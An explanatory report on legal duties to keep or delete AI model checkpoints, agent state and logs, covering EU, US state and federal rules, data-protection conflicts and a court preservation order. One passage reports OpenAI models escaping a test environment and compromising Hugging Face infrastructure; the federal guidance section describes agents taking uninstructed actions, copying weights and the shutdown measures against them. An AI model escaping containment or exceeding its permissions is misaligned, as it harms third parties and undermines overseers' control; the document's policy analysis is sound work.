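# Mandated retention and escrow of AI model checkpoints and agent state

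## What would be kept, and for what purpose?

For AI, mandatory retention is a legal duty to keep earlier versions of a system, and records of what the system did, for a set period. Escrow places a copy with a third party, which releases it only on agreed conditions. Both practices are older than AI. Banks keep transaction records for years, and a company that depends on one supplier's software may ask the supplier to lodge the source code with an escrow agent in case the supplier goes bankrupt. These practices are harder to apply to AI systems because developers replace them so often. A customer harmed by one version may complain only after the developer has replaced it, and by then that version may no longer exist.

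A rule requiring a developer to "keep the model" could mean several things. The developer might have to keep documents about the model, such as test results and a description of the training data. It might have to keep the model itself. Or it might have to stay able to run the model, which also takes the surrounding software, suitable chips and staff who know how to operate both. A developer could meet the first requirement after deleting the model, and the second without being able to run it.

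### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot or similar product is built around a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces this file by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the model's output becomes useful. Anyone who has the weights and the code that goes with them can run the model.

The firm that offers the product adds several layers around the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes these layers for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to carry out tasks, for example by searching the web, changing a database or making a purchase. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions sent to the model with every request. Scaffolding is the ordinary program code that combines the instructions, the user's message and other material into one input for the model and passes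 the model's output to tools. Tools are whatever the agent acts through, such as a browser, a company database or a bank account. Safeguards are filters, sometimes smaller models, that block dangerous requests or answers. Settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and the effort level, which controls how long the model works before it answers.

Two more things, agent state and logs, build up while the system runs. Agent state is what an agent carries from one step or session to the next, including memory, context (the text in front of the model), files, tool settings and unfinished tasks. It can vanish quickly. According to *Using agent memory*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, an agent on the company's platform loses its state at the end of each session unless the customer attaches a memory store, a collection of text files that later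 sessions can read and change. A log is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and other events, and it exists only if someone chose to create one.

A system version is the exact combination of weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and settings in use at a given time. It does not include agent state or logs, because these differ between customers using the same version.

### Why a model's name does not identify what acted

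Firms buy access to models by name, and nearly everything behind a name can change while the name stays the same. Some names are designed to work this way. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its public list of changes to the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models, describes `chat-latest` as a pointer to the latest model in ChatGPT and lists four releases or updates of it between 5 May and 6 August. OpenAI recommends a more specific name for production use, but what runs under a specific name can change too. In March OpenAI corrected a fault in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images but kept the name. A month earlier it had rebuilt the software that runs GPT-5.2, making the model about 40% faster with the same weights. A changelog like this lets a customer date a change but not restore the earlier behaviour.

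Other developers change the weights far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release new weights as often as every five hours.

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay as they were. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes outside the model:

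- On 4 March it lowered the default effort level from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed the decision.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing recur at every turn until 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a limit on the length of answers to the system prompt. It took the line out on 20 April, after wider tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

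From these changes alone, someone who used Opus 4.6 on default settings on 3 March, 20 March, 1 April, 8 April and 18 April could have encountered five different system versions under one model name. Anthropic had full access to its own code but still took over a week to find the bug, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce what users reported. Infrastructure can also affect a model's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025.

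The seller may also not be running the named model at all. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that quietly serves a smaller model from the same family, or a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. The risk grows when a firm buys through a gateway, a reseller that offers many developers' models over one connection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and switches at gateways. Outsiders can sometimes detect a swap. With 200 requests, the method in *API-TAIL* (2026) had at least a 69% chance, in 13 of 16 test settings, of detecting that a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, and it wrongly flagged honest providers no more than about 7% of the time. But the auditor scores the answers against the claimed model on its own machine and needs a batch of them, because a single response cannot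 reveal a partial swap. The method therefore cannot tell a customer which model wrote a particular letter six weeks ago.

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to state the exact model and system version. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) go further and ask for a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving setup that produced it. They call this model version attestation and list it among the capabilities investigators still lack.

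### Checkpoints, training snapshots and hashes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. Developers save many during training and release one from near the end. With the right code, a checkpoint is enough to run the model, but not to resume training exactly where it left off. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, keeps running figures on how each weight has recently been moving; the widely used Adam optimizer keeps two for every weight. The developer needs these figures as well as the position reached in the training data, the state of the random number generators and the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment. A training snapshot is a checkpoint saved with everything needed to resume training from that point. A developer needs a snapshot to go back to just before training went wrong and proceed differently, but an auditor can test an old model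 without one.

Anyone who stores such a file for years will eventually have to show that it is still the same file, and a hash makes that possible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters. The same file gives the same characters on any computer, and the smallest change gives unrelated ones: the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, that of "Hello" 185f8db3. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the contents of a large file, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. (Very short texts are an exception to the secrecy, since an outsider can hash every likely candidate and compare.)

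On the day of release, the developer computes the hash of its weights file and gives the hash to a regulator. Two years later, the developer hands over a file and says it is the original. The regulator hashes that file, and if the two hashes match, the file has not changed since release day. The regulator does not have to hold the model before then. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend signing weights as well as hashing them; a digital signature shows who vouched for the file.

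A matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged since someone recorded its hash. It does not prove that the file produced any given answer, and a developer that hashed the wrong file on release day would pass every later check. A mismatch does not always mean the weights have changed, because saving identical weights in another format changes the hash. If the developer loses the file, the hash cannot be used to recover it.

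### Audit, investigation, reversion

A routine audit is a planned check of whether a system meets a rule or a promise, and it doesn't require an allegation of harm. The auditor tests the system and compares the results with what the developer has written about it. Made-up customers are usually enough for these tests, so the auditor seldom needs real customers' agent memory.

An investigation works backwards from an event, so it needs the exact version of the system involved rather than a similar one. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools, including what a shopping cart held before, during and after the agent used it. Some of this evidence lasts for years and some disappears within seconds, which is one reason investigators may need a preservation order, in which a court or regulator tells the holder to keep particular evidence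 it might otherwise delete.

Reversion, or rollback, puts an earlier system version or agent state back into use. Withdrawal and recall are legal orders that take a product off the market or out of use, without necessarily restoring an older one. A rollback doesn't always involve the weights. Anthropic undid two of its spring changes by restoring a setting and deleting a line of instructions. If the fault is in the weights, the operator needs the old checkpoint and the prompts and scaffolding that went with it, because, as Anthropic notes, each model behaves slightly differently and the company tunes the surrounding product before each release.

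| Item | Routine audit | Investigation | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version in use, or supervised access to it | The exact version that acted | An earlier version without the fault |
| Training snapshot | Rarely | Sometimes, to study how a behaviour arose in training | Only to resume training from an earlier point |
| Instructions, scaffolding, tools, safeguards, settings | As they are now | As they were at the time | As they were alongside the earlier checkpoint |
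| Agent state | Invented test data will usually do | As it stood before and during the event | A copy from before the fault |
| Logs | A sample | Complete for the period | Enough to decide how far back to go |
| Documents and change logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, to find the last sound version |
| Hashes | To confirm which version is under test | To show that evidence is unaltered | To confirm that the right file is going back into use |

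### Four ways to hold it

Retention, in the narrow sense, means that the party that made the item keeps it. This keeps the model under the security of a developer that already knows how to run it. But in a dispute, the party with the most to lose holds the evidence. A hash stored elsewhere can reveal that a file was altered, but it can't replace a missing file.

Under escrow, a third party holds the copy and releases it when an agreed condition occurs, such as a court order or the developer's bankruptcy. Its usefulness depends on how the contract words those conditions and whether the deposited model would run. Weights without the code that serves them are of little use to someone who needs to run the model quickly.

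In a government deposit, a public agency holds the copy and could examine the model without needing a neutral keeper's permission. It would also have a valuable commercial product that it could, in principle, run for itself.

A registry is an official list of models with facts about them, and it need not hold the models themselves. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers of the most capable models would have to enter each qualifying model before release. An entry would include information such as the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, security measures and test results, but not the weights. Developers would update their entries twice a year, which is often enough for a government that wants to know who is making which models. Those updates would be too infrequent to identify the version that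 harmed a particular customer, because a developer releasing checkpoints at Cursor's fastest pace could release more than 800 between updates. A registry could still support the other arrangements if each entry included a hash of a file that the developer or an escrow agent keeps.

### An invented example: the insurer's agent

In this invented example, an insurer runs an agent that answers questions about home policies and opens claims. The insurer rents the agent's model from a vendor and keeps a separate memory for each of 40,000 customers that records how they like to be contacted, what they have claimed for and what the agent has told them. On day 0 the vendor updates the model but keeps the name that the insurer uses for it. On day 42 a claims handler notices that the agent has been telling some customers that their policies cover slow water leaks, which the policies exclude, and has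 been recording this in their memories. The insurer also edited its instructions to the agent during those six weeks, so nobody yet knows whether the new weights, the new instructions or something in the memories caused the error.

The vendor holds the checkpoints from before and after the update, with their hashes, as well as its training data, test results, internal change log and current serving software. It also holds some of the conversations. If its terms resemble those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it deletes business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the law, a separate agreement or the enforcement of its usage policy requires otherwise. Its copies from the first twelve days after the update would then be gone by day 42. If the insurer had chosen the zero-retention option described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the vendor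 would have kept almost nothing after each reply.

The insurer holds its instructions to the agent with their revision history, its scaffolding, tools and safeguards, the current policy database, and a log of customers' messages and the agent's replies, with the model's name on each line. It also holds the 40,000 memories. If they work as *Memory Versions* by Anthropic describes, every change has left an entry with the session or person responsible and a hash of the new text. The platform keeps each entry for at least a set period, unless someone deletes the whole store. Redacting an entry, perhaps at a customer's request, clears both the text and its hash.

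Neither company has kept the following:

- a record that ties each answer to the checkpoint and serving setup that produced it;
- the full text that the model received with each request, once the scaffolding had combined the customer's question, the memory and the policy extracts;
- the policy database as it stood when the agent consulted it;
- the vendor's serving configuration from the days around the update, which later changes have overwritten;
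- the training snapshots from the run that produced the update, which the vendor deleted to free storage.

The insurance regulator has only customers' complaints and whatever the two companies choose or are required to hand over. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar invented case, in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator in their case can preserve only transcripts and the version label that the provider reported, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

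## What do existing laws and official guidance require to be kept?

The insurer and its vendor may not have broken any rule by losing their evidence. No AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to keep a model's weights. These laws mostly require documents, and the EU also requires logs for some systems. In voluntary guidance, US federal agencies ask developers to preserve weights after certain incidents, and an international standard for medical-device software covers weights indirectly.

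### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety parts of those products. Others do jobs listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applicants, scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

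Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system has become risky or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act leaves the details to providers and technical standards. Article 12 does not expressly require logs to identify the checkpoint in use.

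Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

The phrase "under their own control" matters when a firm builds a high-risk system on a rented model. The firm is the system's provider, so it must keep the logs. The model's vendor usually has no such duty, although only the vendor knows which checkpoint produced an answer. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider could use that agreement to obtain checkpoint identifiers, but the Act does not list them.

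Providers must keep documents much longer than logs. Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation, quality-management records, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside certifiers for ten years after the system goes on the market. The technical documentation must state the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, and include dated and signed test reports. If a credit-scoring system went on sale in January 2028, a regulator could still read about its versions in 2037, but by then the provider could lawfully have deleted every old checkpoint and all the logs from the first years.

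Keeping logs for six months would have covered some delays that came to light in 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga cites three: a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and roughly four months passed before Google confirmed a breach by Gemini. Deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed the early records in all three cases. But a rejected job applicant may not suspect the software until a lawyer obtains the employer's files a year later. Six months is short for that kind of harm, so keeping logs longer would depend on the Act's "suits the purpose" wording.

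None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk chapter, including Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. The chapter will apply to systems for the uses listed in the annex from 2 December 2027, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is not obvious how that exemption will apply to a system whose vendor replaces the weights every few weeks.

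The hypothetical insurer would not be covered even after 2027, because its agent answers questions about home policies and the list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build on. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of new models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to regulators on request. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

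Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must cover: the model's design, training method, data, computing power and estimated energy use, and, for systemic-risk models, evaluation results and adversarial testing. The documentation must state the number of parameters, or weights, but need not include the weights themselves.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets no retention period. The Act's closest provision is Article 54, which requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

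The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was drafted for the Commission by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories to the transparency chapter agree to keep earlier versions of the model documentation for ten years after release, so a regulator could see how a developer's account of its model changed.

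The safety and security chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, sets two retention periods of its own. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep the information they gathered about a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or its documentation, whichever is later. That information includes a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them.

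In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the events to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If the events count as a serious incident under the code, OpenAI must keep its documentation of them until at least July 2031. A future investigator could read OpenAI's explanation of why its agents acted as they did, but would need the models to test it, and the code does not require OpenAI to keep them.

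### The order to X about Grok

Regulators can also order an individual company to keep more than the general rules require. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered the social network X to retain all internal documents and data relating to its built-in chatbot, Grok, until the end of 2026. Users had been getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The order extended one from January 2025 about X's recommendation algorithms. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok.

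The power comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Article 72 lets the Commission oblige a very large platform to retain the documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. The announced wording of the order does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that deleting a checkpoint would breach the order, because a checkpoint is "data relating to Grok" in the ordinary sense. X could answer that Article 72 covers only documents. The order also began after the images had spread, so it could not recover a Grok version from the previous autumn if X had already overwritten it.

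### Three American states

According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no single federal law in the United States targets the developers of highly capable models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. The notification must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

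SB 53 has one retention rule. When a developer redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in an amended form that is closer to California's law. An earlier print of the bill, S6953-A, posted on the New York State Senate website, had much stricter record-keeping rules. It would have required large developers to keep their full safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. For the same period, they would have had to keep the reports of a yearly independent audit and test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the procedure. That version did not require developers to keep the model itself, so an outsider could have repeated a test on the original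 model only if the developer had saved it.

Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of these laws. The law firm Akerman compares it to securities regulation, because the state requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and leaves the public to judge them. The law also requires a yearly independent audit, which California's and New York's laws do not.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that all these statutes require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53's text supports this. A developer could file a complete and timely report, delete the checkpoint the next day, and breach none of SB 53's express rules on reporting or retention. The five-year rule wouldn't prevent this because it covers what the developer wrote about the model, not the model itself. The statute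 does treat weights as property to protect. The framework must cover securing unreleased weights against theft, and some thefts count as incidents.

SB 53 contains no duty to retain checkpoints, but California could enforce one that a large developer took on voluntarily. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must explain how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer's framework said it would preserve the relevant checkpoints after an incident, deleting them would violate the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers have little legal reason to make that promise, though.

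General American law on evidence also narrows the gap. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant electronic information. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company loses information because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the information can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable. A developer that has just reported a serious incident would struggle to claim that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. But the vendor in the insurer's case deleted its training snapshots to free storage, possibly before anyone had noticed a problem, and the rule would probably not apply. LaRoche's objection is therefore strongest for the weeks before a harm comes to light.

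### Federal guidance on incidents in training and testing

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications as far as the law permits. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, points out that the Justice Department ties the label to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers many ordinary business tools. The label therefore applies to tools like the insurer's chatbot and does not signal a more advanced technology.

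On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the most detailed federal text on incidents in AI training and testing. Its ten voluntary practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

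The practices concern what the agencies call an SI control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator imposed. Examples include contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments. The agencies treat an agent as instructed if an attacker has hijacked it with hidden text, so such an attack is not itself a control incident. The insurer's agent would not qualify either, because it gave customers wrong information about water leaks but did not break out of any control.

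The fifth practice, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and the practice on shutting agents down call for developers to preserve model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments to the extent needed to investigate, according to The Vanguard USA. No other official text in this comparison calls for AI developers to save weights.

The developer decides how much to keep and for how long. The phrase "to the extent needed to investigate" sets no fixed period, and since the developer normally runs the investigation, it also decides when the investigation is over. The guidance carries no penalty for ending it too early.

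Two of the agencies' other recommendations make preservation harder. They advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers set up for one task and then discarded, and to have mechanisms that can terminate an agent quickly. Both are sensible ways to contain an agent, but either can erase its state before anyone has copied it, so a developer would need to build automatic capture into the shutdown. The agencies also tell developers to watch for channels through which agents could copy weights, and a system that makes evidence copies is another such channel.

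The agencies list clean recovery baselines, which are copies known to be sound from which an organisation can rebuild, among established preparation practices. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. To apply the idea of a clean baseline to a model, a developer would have to know which checkpoint came before the fault, and would therefore have to keep more than the latest one.

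According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, NIST is considering new guidance on logging that would cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the agency's 2 November report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. Participants saw a conflict between saving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has set no deadlines.

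### The Justice Department's question about records

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting crime, and prosecutors consider its quality when deciding whether to charge the company. The accompanying memorandum, from Attorney General Todd Blanche, creates no new legal obligation and prescribes no method of keeping records. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI.

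Blanche nevertheless gives companies a reason to keep more. Robinson explains that prosecutors are to assess whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around its AI use, and of what the system did. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

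The memorandum singles out zero data retention, under which a vendor keeps almost no record of a conversation. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. If the insurer had chosen zero data retention and later came under federal investigation, it could offer only its own log of the conversations, which lacks the model's full input and the checkpoint that answered. The prosecutor would judge whether the log is a reliable account, and may weigh that against the insurer's privacy reasons for storing less.

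The memorandum affects the retention of weights only indirectly, if at all. A bank that uses a vendor's model has no checkpoint to keep, but it could ask the vendor to supply a checkpoint identifier with each answer and to promise to store that checkpoint for some years. If enough large customers asked, vendors might begin to offer such terms, but the memorandum does not require anyone to ask, and it matters only to companies with some reason to fear federal prosecutors.

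### Two older rules, for medical devices and securities

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device of that type goes on the market, or fifteen for implants. The AI Act's ten-year period for high-risk systems starts when the system itself goes on the market. Counting from the last sale suits a product that stays on sale for years while its maker keeps changing it.

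The regulation requires only documents, but under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, manufacturers also archive the released software itself and its configuration items, the separately tracked parts that make up a release. They keep these for the product's lifetime, as the manufacturer defines it, or for the period regulators require if that is longer. They must also document the procedure and environment they used to create the release. The standard dates from 2006 and was not written for large neural networks, but if a device reads X-rays with a trained model, the weights are part of the released software, so the manufacturer would presumably have to archive them too. The rule has been manageable partly because medical software changes slowly. A developer that produces a new checkpoint every five hours would have far more to archive.

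Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers, to keep core trading and accounting records for six years and business communications for three. For decades, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they may instead keep a time-stamped audit trail that records every change and deletion, identifies who made it, and makes it possible to recreate the original. Firms must also name either an outside party or a senior executive who has access to the electronic records and commits to giving them to the SEC if the firm does not.

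The outside party resembles an escrow agent, though it may hold only the means of access to the records and not a separate copy. If a broker's AI agent writes to clients, the three-year rule would cover its messages as it covers an employee's emails, but it would not cover the model that wrote them.

### Where the rules reach the weights

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who keeps | What | How long | Status | Weights? |
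|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
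| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation | No period set; 10 years for the representative of a non-EU provider | Since 2 August 2025 for new models | No, only their number |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Model documentation, evaluations, safety measures; incident records | 10 years; 5 years for incidents | Voluntary, since 2025 | No |
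| Commission order to X | X | Internal documents and data on Grok | Until the end of 2026 | Since January 2026 | Not by name; "data" might include them |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Unredacted originals of published documents | 5 years | Since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Published frameworks, incident reports | No rule on incident evidence, as LaRoche reads them | New York from 1 January 2027; Illinois enacted | No |
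| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations training or testing capable agents | Incident evidence, including environments | As long as an investigation needs | Voluntary, since October 2026 | Yes |
| Department of Justice memorandum | Companies that develop, deploy or use AI | Records that permit a reliable account | No period set | No new duty, since December 2026 | Left to the company |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Technical documentation | 10 years after the last device; 15 for implants | Since May 2021 | No |
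| IEC 62304 | Manufacturers that follow the standard | Released software and its parts | Product lifetime, or the legal period if longer | Standard since 2006 | Yes, if the software contains a model |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Trading records; communications | 6 years; 3 years | In force | No |

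## When must versions or records be deleted instead?

A firm that kept everything a future investigator might want would soon break other rules. European data-protection law limits how long anyone may store personal data, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models built on data they should not have had. A law requiring developers to retain checkpoints or agent records would have to account for both.

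### Personal data in memory, logs and weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Storing such data counts as processing it, so the regulation applies even to a file that nobody opens. Under Article 5, a firm may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of the processing requires, a principle called storage limitation. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the firm must choose one and be able to justify it.

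Article 17 adds a right to erasure. People can demand that a firm delete their data if, for example, it no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. The firm normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

The legal-obligation exception is narrow. A California statute or a New York court order does not qualify, and neither does voluntary guidance such as the US agencies' advice on preserving weights after incidents. The exception covers only what the law requires a firm to keep, for as long as the law requires it. Once the AI Act's log rule takes effect, a credit-scoring firm could refuse to erase a log in the log's third month, but would probably need another reason to refuse in the thirteenth. Each law also yields to the other, because the exception allows for legal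 duties such as the log rule, while the log rule gives way where data-protection law provides otherwise. The Justice Department's question about zero data retention puts pressure on American companies to keep data, and Robinson lists the treatment of retention choices made for privacy laws as something to watch.

Agent memory is the easiest of the three to handle. Suppose a customer leaves the insurer in the earlier example and asks it to erase what the agent remembers about her. The insurer no longer needs an entry saying that she prefers phone calls. Under the legal-claims exception, it can keep the entry showing that the agent told her slow leaks were covered, because it may need that entry if she sues over the answer. The insurer can sort the entries because each customer has a separate memory in readable text.

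Erasing data from backups is harder. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data-protection authorities agree on how to read the GDPR, reported on a joint enforcement effort by 32 authorities. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026) lists backups among the recurring problems. The full snapshot of agent state that an investigator would want is also a backup. If the insurer took one every night, an entry erased today would remain in earlier snapshots until they expired.

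The insurer could justify keeping the agent's logged answers until customers can no longer sue over them. In Germany the ordinary limit is three years from the end of the year in which the customer learned of the claim. That would not justify keeping every idle remark in the same conversations, or what customers said about their neighbours.

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether model weights contain personal data. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. The board treats a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set and that a query could produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must judge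 this case by case, considering every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, but a model tuned on recordings to imitate one person's voice cannot count as anonymous.

The board notes that research on extracting training data is moving quickly, so under this test a checkpoint that counts as anonymous in 2026 might not in 2031, even if the file is unchanged. Older checkpoints may also hold more personal data. The EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping favour developers who take steps against memorisation, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*. A retention rule would preserve models made before developers took those steps.

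The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the training data. Where partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and a regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The board also suggests letting people report a model that repeats their personal data, so that the developer can reproduce the output and try unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove or suppress what the model learned. The developer needs the checkpoint that produced the output to reproduce it, but that checkpoint still contains the person's data after the developer has applied unlearning to the current model.

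### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

An American court has already faced the conflict between preserving and deleting records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers followed. They claim that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for users, which makes users' conversations evidence. OpenAI stored conversations by default but purged them within 30 days after a user deleted them.

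On 22 January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The publishers later returned with figures on how much had been deleted. On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

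The next day, OpenAI (2025) protested in a letter to Judge Wang that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to reconsider on 16 May, concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be the most likely to delete their chats. At a hearing on 27 May, she said the order was "not forever" and the data would stay out of public view, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

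On 3 June OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, enough for a representative sample, and that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide what they had done. The order also covered the logs of companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, even though those companies could not selectively delete them. OpenAI estimated that full compliance would take months of engineering work; the public copy of its filing redacts the cost. It also argued that, by the publishers' own figures, at least 99.994% of the data had nothing to do with their claims. If the remaining 0.006% were also the relevant share of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI already kept, more than a million of them could still be relevant.

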